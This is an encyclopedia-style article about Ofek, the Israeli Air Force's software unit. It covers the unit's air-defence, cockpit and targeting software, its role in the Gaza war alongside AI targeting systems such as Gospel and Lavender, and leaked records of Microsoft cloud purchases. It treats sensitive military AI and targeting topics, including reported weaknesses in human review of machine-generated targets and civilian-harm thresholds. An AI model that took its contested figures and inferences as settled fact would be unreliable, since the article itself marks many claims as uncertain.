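# Ofek, the Israeli Air Force's software unit

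## What the Ofek unit is and what it builds

Ofek, also called Ofek 324, is the software unit of the Israeli Air Force, a branch of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). It writes and runs the air force's operational software, which commanders, controllers and pilots use during missions. Its products include displays that show aircraft and missiles in Israeli skies, computers fitted to fighter jets, software for drone operators, and tools that turn raw intelligence into targets. Ofek is Hebrew for "horizon". The unit has no connection with Israel's spy satellites of the same name.

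In January 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported, based on leaked records, that Ofek had used Microsoft services during the Gaza war. Most of what the public knows about the unit's everyday work comes from its officers, who have spoken to Israeli newspapers within the limits of military secrecy.

### History

The air force created Ofek in December 2005 by merging two older computing units. Unit 180, founded in 1959, handled combat support systems, and Mamdas, founded in 1967, handled operational ones. About half a year later, the new unit went through its first war, the Second Lebanon War of 2006. The science news site Hayadan still described Ofek as the air force's "technological computing unit" when it reported an early visit by the science minister Daniel Hershkowitz, who was accompanied by the head of the air force's equipment division. Ofek remains subordinate to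 the air force's Equipment Group.

In 2015 the unit shifted its focus to operational technology and intelligence, though Mamdas had already worked on operational systems for decades. That spring Ofek's chief technology officer, a major who gave only the name Ophir, told The Jerusalem Post that the unit had developed the air force's main command-and-control network, which commanders use to follow and direct their forces. Ofek was then learning from the previous summer's war in Gaza, above all how to share intelligence quickly with the ground forces and the navy. Data analysts had joined the programmers. Israel expected its first F-35 jets at the end of 2016, and Ofek was preparing to link them to the older F-15s and F-16s so that the new squadrons would not become "islands". The unit also made a tablet-like device that lists enemy targets for pilots, which Ophir said a 15-year-old could develop,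 as well as cyber defences and electronic warfare equipment to protect aircraft.

### Structure and size

Ofek has nine sub-units on three bases. Its headquarters is at HaKirya, the military compound in Tel Aviv. Five of the sub-units develop software, and one, Matan, is responsible for intelligence systems.

| Sub-unit | Work | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters unit | Personnel and logistics; its head is also Ofek's deputy commander | HaKirya and Tzrifin |
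| Ma'at | Keeping networks and systems running; cyber defence | Tzrifin and HaKirya |
| Infrastructure Engineering Unit | The infrastructure beneath the unit's systems | HaKirya |
| Engineering Unit | Testing new technology; AI, big data and interface design | HaKirya and Tzrifin |
| Ma'am | Software: command and control for senior commanders | HaKirya |
| Matan | Software: air force intelligence systems | HaKirya |
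| Matas | Software: flying squadrons and drones | Tzrifin |
| Mahan | Software: air defence | Palmachim |
| Ma'av | Software: computers aboard aircraft | Tzrifin |

The fullest public account of the unit's size comes from an interview that its then commander, Col. Dedi Meller, gave in April 2024 for Ynetnews' *The nervous system behind Israel's successful defense against Iranian threats*. Ofek then had hundreds of engineers and developers. About a tenth of its people were ultra-Orthodox men and women whom the IDF employs as civilians, and reservists made up a third of the unit at the height of the Gaza war. The IDF roughly estimated that developing Ofek's projects in the civilian technology industry would cost about half a billion shekels a year. This figure is not the unit's budget, and Ynetnews did not report how the military arrived at it. Meller's name had been secret until the interview,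 and public listings now identify the commander only as Colonel A.

### From target bank to cockpit

A target bank is a military's database of potential strike targets, which can be places or people. The targeting cycle is the series of steps from finding a target to checking what an attack on it achieved. Col. Rotem Beshi, who commands Matzpen, the IDF unit that builds operational data systems for all branches of the military, described the steps in a 2026 interview with The Jerusalem Post. Intelligence staff find a target, operational staff take it up, and concrete planning, approval and the attack follow. The last step is battle damage assessment, a check of what the strike hit and how badly it was damaged.

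Ofek has built software for several stages of this cycle. One of its sub-units makes tools that analyse raw intelligence data to generate targets for the air force's aircraft, according to Ynetnews. The article doesn't name the sub-unit, but the work matches Matan's. Another sub-unit develops the planning and control systems that the air force commander and senior officers use in their bunker at military headquarters. Meller also mentioned an AI application for assessing bomb damage. These descriptions don't show how much the choice of a target depends on Ofek's tools, or what an officer must check before approving it.

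Ofek also makes software for the cockpit. It has fitted F-15s and F-16s with an extra computer, which the unit calls "generic avionics". The computer shows the pilot the aircraft's own position, other aircraft, the target and further details of the mission, and it receives updates from the ground during the flight. Before these computers were added, crews learned of a moved target, a new threat or a change in the weather over the communication network. Israel is one of the few countries that American manufacturers allow to add such computers to older aircraft. Each one runs independently, so Ofek can install new software on it without waiting for a new aircraft.

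Ofek tests every change in laboratories with cockpit simulators, which contain the same components as the real aircraft apart from the wings, engine and fuel systems. Technicians train for at least a year before working there, and pilots take part in the tests. The unit has also written drone software that gives the operator recommendations during a mission, based on conditions in the field.

A cloud platform, such as Microsoft's Azure, rents out storage, computing power and AI tools from the provider's data centres, so customers do not have to buy and maintain the equipment. An air-gapped system is a computer system kept disconnected from the internet and other public networks, usually to protect secrets. Customers normally reach a commercial cloud over the internet, so to use the same kind of software on an air-gapped system, someone has to install a copy inside the closed network.

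### The air-defence software

Ofek's officers have spoken most openly about air defence. It starts with sensors, mainly radars, which Israeli defence companies build as part of the country's missile-defence systems: Iron Dome against short-range rockets, David's Sling against longer-range ones, and Arrow against ballistic missiles. The sensors send raw data to two Ofek systems. The older one produces what the unit calls the "sky picture", a view of everything flying above or around Israel, and the other produces the picture of ballistic threats.

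A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts, so a defender can predict roughly where it will land from a few good measurements of its position and speed. A drone or cruise missile flies under power and can turn at any moment, so the defender has to keep tracking it.

The software first works out whether each object is dangerous or something harmless, such as a large bird. If it is dangerous, the software determines whether it is an aircraft, a drone or a ballistic missile, which type it is, whether it is friendly or hostile, where it is heading and when it should arrive. Meller told Ynetnews that the hardest part is detection, which the sensors handle, and that once enough data comes in, even very raw data, the algorithm can identify the threat.

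The same calculations are used to warn the public. Ofek's ballistic system predicts where and when a missile will land, and the Home Front Command, the part of the IDF that protects civilians, uses the prediction to alert only the areas at risk. Ofek already had this role in 2015, when Ophir told The Jerusalem Post that the unit developed the whole chain, from detecting a launch to deciding whom to alert. The Home Front Command was responsible for activating it. Ophir added that some of the soldiers in charge of these systems were not yet 20.

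Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 severely tested this software. Shortly before two in the morning, more than 300 munitions, including drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, were heading for different targets in Israel. Dozens of fighter jets from several countries were flying among them, along with interceptor missiles fired from land and sea. Ofek's systems tracked the drones and cruise missiles and managed their interception by Israeli and allied aircraft. According to Ynetnews, the unit faced two new demands that night. It had to supply each aircraft with precise information at every moment and design the command-and-control system that coordinated them all.

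Ofek had also installed a new AI capability shortly before the attack to distinguish types of ballistic missile more reliably, so that the defenders could deal first with the ones that worried them most and keep at least those away from strategic sites. The unit's AI engineers helped develop the algorithms. Meller credited AI and new sensors with a "dramatic improvement" in the software's accuracy, but gave no measurements.

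Ynetnews reported, without giving a source, that Israel's defences intercepted 99% of the threats. The figure covers the whole defence, including the radars, interceptor missiles, pilots and foreign forces that took part. Such a result would have been very unlikely if the software had confused drones with friendly jets, so the figure is evidence in Ofek's favour. However, it does not show how much the unit's programs contributed, let alone what the late AI addition changed.

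### Ofek among the IDF's software units

In 2024 Ynetnews called Ofek the largest software unit in the IDF apart from Lotem, which served the whole military, and noted that Ofek got less attention than Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. Lotem has since closed. The IDF's C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate, which builds the military's networks and computer systems, reorganised at the end of 2025 (Globes, *IDF restructures tech divisions*, 2 December 2025). One of the resulting divisions, Bina, is responsible for AI.

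Bina took over most of the IDF's existing AI units, according to Ynetnews' *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'*. The article lists Matzpen; Mamram, the IDF's central computing unit; a unit called Shahar; the AI Center of Excellence; and the military's software school. CTech's *From drones to warnings* (2026) lists the same five. Neither list includes Ofek, probably because Ofek belongs to the air force and the five belonged to the directorate. This is an inference, however, from a list that covers only "most" units and may be incomplete. The new division's remit overlaps with Ofek's. Fabian's *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate* describes the division's task as developing information systems for the entire military, including big data, AI and cloud computing.

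The overlap is clearest in the planning of air strikes. Beshi told The Jerusalem Post that a system under Matzpen's management, LOCHEM, handled all the planning for Israel's attacks on Iran in the 2026 war, beginning with work alongside the air force's own Iran unit. According to Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, which spells the name "Loham", the system links the target bank to the aircraft, munitions, fuel and ground forces available for an attack. Commanders can use it to plan waves of strikes involving hundreds of aircraft, and each plan becomes a mission that reaches the pilot. LOCHEM first went into operation in the June 2025 war with Iran, after years of development. Beshi called it the core system the air force relies on for strike planning.

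That is somewhat hard to reconcile with the 2024 account, in which an Ofek sub-unit builds the planning systems for the air force's commanders. LOCHEM may have replaced some of Ofek's software, or the two may work together, with Matzpen's system assigning aircraft to targets and Ofek's sending the details to the cockpit. Beshi's remarks fit either reading. Beshi told Ynetnews that the IDF is cutting back on "branch-specific local solutions" as more headquarters adopt the shared systems, but told The Jerusalem Post that each arm of the military, including the air force, still has its own smaller data managers for its specific needs. Ofek fits that description, though Beshi did not name it. Beshi and, two years earlier, Meller were each describing their own unit's achievements, and neither had much reason to discuss what other units contributed.

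Ofek's part in improving missile warnings is also unclear. Beshi said Matzpen's joint research with military intelligence, the air force and the Home Front Command's districts had shrunk the area in which people receive an alert. Early in the 2026 war, a first warning of a possible ballistic missile hit covered about two million people; later the number fell to 900,000 and sometimes lower. Ofek's ballistic software was the basis of the warning system in 2024, so the air force's share of this work may well have been Ofek's, but The Jerusalem Post did not report which air force unit took part. "Rom", a system from Matzpen, which is outside the air force, now manages data on low-altitude airspace. CTech reported that it uses AI to identify hostile drones and passes the data to the air force.

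Another reorganisation may affect Ofek's work on drones. L'Orient Today's *Israeli army to launch unmanned systems and AI branch* noted that the IDF had so far spread unmanned vehicles and AI across its ground forces, air force and navy. It is now gathering them into a new branch, which the chief of staff, Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir, planned to inaugurate by early December 2026, according to CTech. The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION* (2026), reporting a speech by Zamir on 2 November, described the branch as already set up. That article does not mention Ofek, and it is unclear whether the unit's drone programmers will move to the new branch or stay with the air force.

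## What officers and analysts say about Ofek's part in the Gaza war

The main on-record account of Ofek's work in the Gaza war is Meller's interview with Ynetnews in April 2024, six months into the war. Outside analysts have written at length about Israeli air strikes and targeting software in Gaza, but they mostly discuss the military as a whole or Unit 8200.

Meller had risen through various roles at Ofek over 18 years and was well placed to know what it had built. But he was also a serving officer talking about secret systems, which Ynetnews described only "within security constraints". Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished 14 months into the war. His interview is therefore good evidence that the software existed and that the military did not mind the public knowing about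 it, but not of how well it worked, because he had little reason to mention failures and gave no test results. The same law keeps most critics inside the military anonymous, so their accounts are hard to check too.

### Software written during the war

Ofek installed hundreds of software versions in the first six months of the war, about six times the peacetime rate, Meller said. The versions ranged from minor improvements to major releases, so the count reflects how busy the unit was but not how much its systems changed. Meller attributed the pace to the intensity of the work and the unit's many reservists. On the first Friday of the war, he asked three former Ofek commanders, by then senior technology executives, for advice. All three left with reserve duty orders, and each led a significant task for months.

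Ofek's AI engineers usually improve the unit's existing systems, but during the war they also produced stand-alone AI applications. Meller gave two examples, one that helped plan flight paths and one that helped assess bombing damage. The first is used to plan a strike and the second to check its results, so neither chooses a target. Meller did not explain what data the applications used or how much officers relied on the results.

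The sub-unit that makes Ofek's target-generating tools is the part of Ofek closest to the choice of targets. Ynetnews mentioned it in only one sentence, in a general description of Ofek rather than in the passages on Gaza, so it is unclear whether the tools use AI, who operates them, and whether they produce finished targets or suggestions for an analyst to investigate.

Meir Finkel, a reserve brigadier general, heads research at the Dado Center, a military studies institute. He wrote the article on air support in an examination of the air force's role in Gaza, published in *Aerospace & Defense*, a Tel Aviv University journal (Heller, Finkel and colleagues, 2024). Finkel writes that Military Intelligence provides most of the information for strikes on infrastructure, launchers and senior operatives in built-up areas, and that the Shin Bet security service contributes when the target is a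 senior leader. If Ofek's tools were used in such strikes, they probably worked largely on material that other organisations had collected.

Ofek also connected field commanders' command-and-control systems over a high-bandwidth link, giving pilots and air force commanders a live view of where Israeli ground troops were. This mattered because the air force was bombing much closer to its own side than before, so an outdated position could easily get soldiers killed. From the 1950s until the mid-2010s, fighter jets could only strike targets at least 1,000 metres from the troops furthest forward. The air force cut this distance to a few hundred metres in 2015, and Heller and colleagues report that it struck as close as 100 metres in dozens of cases in Gaza.

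Air force headquarters also needed to see where the target was relative to the army's armoured vehicles before it approved a strike. For this it relied on a battle-management system called Masuah ("Torch"), which had trouble with the large number of users in such a small area. Finkel does not mention Ofek in connection with Masuah, and Meller did not name the systems his unit had linked, so it is unclear whether they were describing the same network. Either way, the benefit Meller described was knowing where Israeli troops were, which does not tell a pilot where civilians are.

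### The ten-minute example

Meller illustrated the gain in speed with a building that ground troops urgently need the air force to destroy. Giving the pilot its precise location and other complex details by voice takes about ten minutes, Meller told Ynetnews, and "double the time" if there are several targets. The new link sends all the data to the aircraft at once, at the push of a button, so the delay no longer grows with each extra target. Meller did not say how long the crew then needs to read and check the data.

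The link shortens the time between approving a strike and carrying it out. It does not speed up finding the target, checking the intelligence, estimating how many civilians are nearby or approving the attack. Ynetnews claimed more broadly that new processes had "dramatically" shortened the time from acquiring a target to striking it, but Meller's example supports this only for the time after approval.

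The saving is still large compared with the length of an urgent strike. The air force handles many of these with what it calls the "flash" technique, in which a brigade (a formation of several battalions) sends its request straight to air force headquarters, bypassing the division and the regional command. The bomb falls less than an hour after the request. Ten minutes is at least a sixth of that time, and handling three targets by voice, one by one, would take the controller half an hour or more.

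According to Heller and colleagues, the air force had carried out about 7,000 flash strikes by February 2024. They write that Israel had attacked 30,000 targets in Gaza by the middle of that month, so flash strikes made up roughly a quarter. How much of their speed came from Ofek is unknown. In describing the technique, Finkel credits the shorter chain of command, four years of practice before the war and improvements during the first weeks of fighting, but does not mention a new data link. It is unclear whether the figure of less than an hour includes the time that the link saved.

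In that hour, headquarters still has to decide how large a bomb to use and check how far the target is from friendly troops, whether it is a sensitive site such as a United Nations facility, and how many civilians the strike might harm. Ground commanders have practised these decisions alongside air force officers since 2019. Meller did not say whether the minutes saved on the radio went into these checks or into hitting more targets.

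Urgent strikes leave the least time for such checks. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a July 2024 commentary, Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, wrote that the rules for strikes on targets that appear suddenly are often looser than for planned ones, and that planners have less time to estimate civilian deaths. The IDF apparently shifted towards these strikes as it used up the targets it had stored before the war, Sylvia wrote. The commentary gives Sylvia's own views, not RUSI's. Meller's building is a target of this sort, supplied by troops on the ground rather than an intelligence database.

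### Gospel, Lavender and the target bank

Most of the public debate about Israeli targeting software concerns two other systems. Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, recommends places to strike, such as buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers. The NZ Herald article describes it as combining the estimates of hundreds of smaller prediction programs, which search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media data. One program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the accepted ones to the target bank.

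Lavender recommends people. It gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed their address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files.

Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the IDF, said analysts had previously produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while Gospel generated 100 a day. In November 2023 the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets.

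Experts disagree about how much of this work the software did by itself. In an earlier RUSI commentary, *Israel's Targeting AI*, Sylvia doubted that even the IDF would trust a program to weigh so many kinds of intelligence and produce finished targets. Sylvia thought it more likely that the software found patterns in the data and people created the targets, but became less confident of this after the reports about Lavender. In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) classed both programs as decision-support systems, which help commanders and analysts make decisions, but argued that the number of targets struck made meaningful human control at every stage unlikely.

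OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) attributes Gospel to Unit 8200, citing posts on the Israeli military's website, and notes that the system won an innovation award in 2020. The NZ Herald article also attributes Gospel to the unit, and adds that Yossi Sariel, who became the unit's commander in February 2021, championed the system. The article discusses Lavender, which dates from 2020, as part of the unit's turn to AI, but is less explicit about who wrote it.

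None of these reports links Ofek to either system, and Ynetnews mentioned neither in its interview with Meller. Ofek's systems may well have handled targets that Gospel recommended, but this is an inference from the unit's general role. The IDF said that intelligence from its target centre reached forces on the ground, in the air and at sea in real time. Some software had to carry it to the aircraft, and Ofek writes planning and cockpit software for the air force.

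Even proof that Ofek stored such targets would not show that it chose them, because other people decide what goes into a target bank. A unit that runs a bank keeps the records available, controls who can open them and passes them on to planners and pilots. According to the people the Washington Post interviewed, analysts before the war had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it before it entered the bank.

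The design of the software can still affect those decisions. Analysts could click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. One former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew. Commanders have less chance to question a recommendation when they cannot see its source. No public source describes what Ofek's own target tools show their users.

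### Speed, accuracy and harm to civilians

Ynetnews also reported that Ofek's wartime work included refining algorithms to distinguish hostile targets from civilians and reduce unnecessary harm. This is the reporter's wording, not a quotation from Meller. The article does not specify whether the algorithms examined drone video, phone data or something else. It gives no error rate and describes no test.

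Without an error rate, readers can learn little from the claim about the danger to civilians. Suppose a program checks 1,000 people, 20 of whom are fighters, and classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. It will flag 19 fighters and 49 civilians as hostile, so most of the people it flags will be civilians. A refined algorithm could be much more accurate than the one it replaced and still flag many civilians.

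The public evidence about error rates concerns Lavender. +972 Magazine, which RUSI cites, reported that Lavender wrongly identified people about 10% of the time and that the IDF considered this tolerable. That figure cannot be assumed to hold for Ofek's algorithms, which may do a different job.

Sylvia argues more broadly that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to make it more accurate. AI could in principle improve accuracy by giving analysts more information about each target. In Gaza, however, reports described human checks that lasted less than a minute, and the IDF struck so many targets that thorough analysis of each one seemed unlikely. Sylvia also distinguishes precision, which means a bomb is likely to hit the place the crew aimed at, from discrimination, which means a strike hits only the intended target. A 900-kilogram guided bomb can land exactly on its coordinates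 and still kill people far outside the building. Ofek's link may deliver coordinates with fewer mistakes than a voice call, but it will also deliver them reliably when the wrong building has been chosen.

The IDF rejects the criticism. It told the Washington Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation from the military's data-processing systems. The IDF's reply included no figures that would let outsiders compare strikes with and without the tools.

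The reports of hasty checks don't contradict the sign-off rule, because an officer's signature shows who was responsible for a strike but not how carefully anyone had examined the evidence. According to the NZ Herald article, analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender. At the start of the war, the military reduced the number of pieces of human-derived intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the predictions at all.

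The same soldier described a program for estimating how many civilians were present, which his unit used before a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided the estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25% or less, a commander could decide whether to bomb the building. In a district of 4,000 residents, an estimate of 1,000 people would be low enough. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. The article does not say who wrote the program, and nothing links it to Ofek.

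Even a perfect estimate would not have prevented civilian deaths, because commanders decide how many they will accept. In 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant, according to Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF. During the Gaza war it rose to about 15 for a single low-level Hamas member, according to the Israeli human rights organisation Breaking the Silence, which cited soldiers' testimonies. The IDF says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. It is hard to judge the software by the death toll, because a higher limit increases the number of deaths while a more accurate program reduces it.

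A comparison with earlier urban battles is also inconclusive. Heller and colleagues estimate that 20,000 civilians were killed in Gaza, about 0.9% of the population, by subtracting the IDF's estimate of dead militants from the Gaza health ministry's total. They calculate that air and artillery strikes killed between 0.5% and 1.5% of the civilians in Mosul and Raqqa when an international coalition fought the Islamic State there. By that measure Gaza was not unusual, but the result depends on the IDF's estimate. It also measures deaths as a share of the population, whereas Sylvia criticizes the number of civilians killed per strike.

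Meller's only figure for the Gaza strikes was the time saved in sending targets to pilots. That fits Sylvia's view that speed was the main gain, though a faster link doesn't rule out careful checks beforehand. Sylvia also found no sign that the IDF was learning from its strikes, and +972 reported that it had stopped damage assessments altogether for strikes on junior militants. However, Ofek's application for assessing bombing damage shows that the air force was still examining the results of at least some attacks. Meller did not say whether the application counted civilian casualties as well as damaged buildings, or whether anyone used its findings to correct the software that had helped choose the targets.

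## What the leaked Microsoft records show about Ofek

The claim that Ofek used Microsoft services comes from leaked commercial documents, which four newsrooms reported on 23 January 2025. +972 Magazine investigated jointly with Local Call and the Guardian, and published *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. The American outlet Drop Site News, which had supplied part of the material to the others, published a separate report, *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers* (Grim and Ahmed, 2025). The leak contained records from Israel's Defense Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. According to Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication that summarised the Guardian's article, the documents run from October 2023 to the end of June 2024, though several published figures use earlier months for comparison.

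Commercial records are good evidence of who bought a service and what it cost, but not of how the buyer used it. +972 Magazine acknowledged that the documents do not specify how the various units used the storage and AI tools. Its reporters learned some of this by interviewing people in the military, the ministry and the arms industry, but none of the interviews they quoted concerned Ofek.

### The claim about Ofek

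+972 Magazine mentions Ofek once, in a list of units that used Microsoft's Azure services. It describes Ofek as responsible for managing the "target bank" for air strikes. The list also includes Matzpen; Sapir, which maintains military intelligence's computer infrastructure; and the Military Advocate General's Corps, which prosecutes soldiers and Palestinians. Being on the list therefore doesn't prove that a unit used Azure in combat.

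The Guardian was more specific about the product. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary, the air force unit that manages the target databases used Microsoft's "suite of communications and messaging systems". This may mean little more than email and chat, which a unit with hundreds of engineers would need whatever it built. Ynet's *Not just Google*, another summary of the Guardian's article, said the military used Azure for email and file management as well as to support combat and intelligence, but named only the air force, not Ofek.

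Ofek may have received its messaging software through a general military contract. Who Profits, a research group that tracks companies' business with the Israeli military and settlements, reports that the Defense Ministry issued a tender in April 2023 to supply the military with Microsoft 365, a package of office, email and chat programs, for three years. The tender was worth tens of millions of shekels. No source connects it to Ofek.

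Other outlets made the claim stronger. Arab News' *Microsoft’s ties to IDF deepened during Gaza war, investigation reveals* (2025) says Ofek used Microsoft services "to develop" target banks. By April, Middle East Eye's *Inside the campaign to end Microsoft's collaboration with the Israeli army* said that Ofek, Unit 8200 and Unit 81, a military intelligence technology unit, used Microsoft products to build "kill lists". Neither article cites new evidence about Ofek. The change probably came from shortening the original sentence, which mentioned the target databases to explain what kind of unit Ofek was. The shorter versions say Ofek used Microsoft's services to make them. In 2026, rights groups including Amnesty International kept closer to the original wording in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which lists "Ofek 324" as a reported recipient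 of Azure services and describes the unit's job separately.

The claim that Ofek was a Microsoft customer is well supported. Both +972 and the Guardian reported it from the documents, although they were working together on the same leak. Grim and Ahmed don't name Ofek, but they write that the air force made "significant deals" with Microsoft immediately after the Gaza offensive began. The claim that Ofek manages target databases rests mainly on +972's description, for which the magazine gives no source. It fits Ynetnews' earlier report that an Ofek sub-unit makes tools for generating targets, but making such tools is not the same as running the databases. Neither +972 nor Drop Site claimed that the databases ran on Microsoft's systems.

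Microsoft at first did not reply to +972 and declined to comment to the Guardian. The IDF also declined to comment, and the Defense Ministry told the Turkish news agency Anadolu, "We will not comment on this matter" (TRT World, *Leaked papers reveal Microsoft's deep links with Israel during Gaza war*). OpenAI, whose GPT-4 language model Microsoft sells through Azure, said only that it "does not have a partnership with the IDF". That can be true even if the military used GPT-4 heavily, because the military bought it from Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI later noted that its usage policies prohibit customers from developing weapons with its products.

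### Where the military kept its target data

The public evidence suggests that the military kept its target data on its own servers. Col. Racheli Dembinsky, commander of the computing unit Mamram, described the arrangement at the "IT for IDF" conference near Tel Aviv on 10 July 2024. +972 and Local Call obtained a recording and published an account of it that August. Responsible Statecraft later reposted the account as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*.

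Dembinsky said that Mamram ran an "operational cloud" on internal military servers and called it a "weapons platform". It held live video from drones over Gaza, applications for marking bombing targets, and command and control systems. When the ground invasion began in late October 2023, new users overloaded the system. Mamram switched on all the spare servers in the army's warehouses and set up another data centre, but this was not enough, and the military decided to "go outside, to the civilian world". Dembinsky's slides showed the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. She said that the companies' storage, computing power and above all AI had brought "very significant operational effectiveness". She did not say which services the military had bought or what it had used them for.

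The rights groups behind the Access Now letter take these remarks to mean that commercial clouds were essential for maintaining the military's target database. This goes further than +972's account, in which the target-marking applications run on the internal cloud and the commercial services relieve a general shortage of capacity. Moving other work to Azure could have freed servers for the target data, so Microsoft may have helped keep the database running without hosting it. Who Profits also places the target database on Mamram's military cloud. Lotem's commander, Brig. Gen. Yael Grossman, gave a similar account in February 2024, telling The Jerusalem Post that officers were managing the war from the IDF's privately built clouds and that her staff had created extra ones to handle the new data.

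The IDF told +972 in August 2024 that it keeps classified information on "segregated networks" and does not transfer it to civilian providers. It also said it had not moved the attack systems on its internal cloud to the companies' public clouds. This statement deserves some doubt, because the same investigation found that Military Intelligence had stored material from its mass surveillance of Gaza on Amazon's servers. Three people who took part in attacks said this material sometimes provided supplementary information before air strikes. A security source also said the military had considered moving an overloaded intelligence system, which was the basis of many attacks in Gaza, to a public cloud.

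However, the military seems to treat raw intelligence and finished targets differently. Some security sources told +972 that information collected broadly about a population was not especially sensitive until analysts turned it into targets. Anatoly Kushnir, co-founder of Comm-IT, an Israeli company that helps military units move to the cloud, said that some intelligence was on commercial clouds but that the "operational side" was "definitely not there". Semafor reported that Microsoft blocked some of Unit 8200's services in September 2025 over the unit's intercepted phone calls, which were also raw intelligence. A target bank holds finished targets, so it is probably among the last things the military would put on Azure.

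### The military-wide figures

The leak's best-known numbers describe the whole Israeli military. They have several different baselines, which press reports often leave out. The last row of the table comes from Grim and Ahmed, and the others come from +972 Magazine.

| What the military used | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI services, October 2023 | 7 times as much | September 2023 |
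| Azure AI services, March 2024 | 64 times as much | September 2023 |
| GPT-4, from October 2023 | 20 times as much | The period before the war |
| Azure storage, monthly average for the first six months of the war | 60% more | Monthly average for the four months before the war |
| Azure storage, April 2024 | Over 155% more | June 2023 |

The two storage figures are compatible because one compares averages over several months and the other compares two single months. If the military had stored 100 units of data in June 2023 and added 15.5 units every month, it would have had 255 in April 2024, a rise of 155%. The average would have been about 123 units for June to September and about 201 for October to March, a rise of 63%. Steady growth that began before the war would therefore produce nearly the same two figures. Grim and Ahmed describe a dramatic spike after 7 October, and there may have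 been one, but these two percentages do not prove it.

AI use grew sevenfold in a single month, which is much harder to explain as an existing trend. But multiples this large often start from a small base, and the articles do not give the amount for September 2023. The military had begun buying GPT-4 only in August 2023, so the prewar baseline for that product covers about two months. OpenAI's terms prohibited "military and warfare" uses until the company removed the clause in January 2024.

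Translation made up about half of the military's average monthly use of Azure's AI services during the first year of the war, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The military also bought a speech-to-text tool and a document-analysis tool. Translation and transcription are more obviously useful to an intelligence service that listens to calls in Arabic than to a unit that writes cockpit and air-defence software, though Ofek's intelligence sub-unit might have used them.

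Between October 2023 and June 2024, the Defense Ministry also bought 19,000 hours of engineering support from Microsoft for $10 million, or about $526 an hour. That is roughly 13 engineers working full-time (160 hours a month) for nine months. Data Center Dynamics describes the $10 million as payment for computing and storage, but +972 and Drop Site say it was for support. The ministry was considering another $30 million of support projects in 2024. Its whole contract with Microsoft, including Azure, was much larger, but Grim and Ahmed could not determine the total from the documents.

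These totals can't be broken down to give a figure for Ofek. Microsoft calls the Defense Ministry an umbrella customer, under which individual military units can sign their own contracts and pay from their own budgets. Dozens of units bought services, and the published reports don't give Ofek's orders, spending or storage. A few heavy users could account for most of the growth. Ofek's use of AI could have risen more than 64-fold, or Ofek could have bought only messaging software. It is also unclear whether Ofek received any of the support hours. The Access Now letter says they went to intelligence units such as Unit 8200 and Unit 9900, which would leave little or nothing for Ofek, whereas +972 writes more generally that dozens of units bought engineering services.

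### Purchases for air-gapped systems

About a third of the military's purchases were for air-gapped systems. +972 Magazine argues that this makes it more likely that the military used the tools for combat and intelligence, not just for logistics or office work. The magazine does not say whether this means a third of the orders or a third of their total value.

The inference is reasonable but not very strong. Militaries isolate their most secret systems, including those used in combat. But an air gap shows only that the owner wanted to protect the data, which could also be personnel files, maintenance records or ordinary correspondence between officers. The interviews are better evidence of operational use. Two sources in Unit 8200 confirmed that Military Intelligence had bought Azure storage and AI services for gathering intelligence, and seven people in the ministry, the army and the arms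 industry said the army had come to depend more on civilian cloud companies for its operations in Gaza. These accounts concern Military Intelligence and the army as a whole.

Microsoft sells AI that works without an internet connection. Its technical documentation describes "disconnected containers", packaged programs that a customer downloads and runs on its own machines. The customer must apply for access, be a strategic customer or partner of Microsoft, and pay for a yearly plan in advance. The programs include translation, speech-to-text and document analysis, three of the four kinds of AI service that +972 found in the records. In 2022, Itai Binyamin, an AI expert then working with Azure, showed Mamram graduates how Microsoft's facial recognition could pick out the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in a news video, and said the company's AI could run on servers cut off from the internet.

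The remaining service, GPT-4, is not listed in the current documentation. +972 could not tell from the leaked documents whether the military had used it on air-gapped systems. It could have, because Microsoft can make special arrangements for some customers. Microsoft reportedly supplied its model to the CIA on a closed system for analysing top-secret documents.

Offline software makes it harder to say whether Ofek's databases "ran on Microsoft". Ofek could have used a Microsoft program to translate intelligence inside a closed network, and the results could have gone into a target record, without any of the data reaching Azure. In that case, the IDF's statement that its classified data stays on its own networks would still be true. No published record shows that Ofek did this or made any of the air-gapped purchases.

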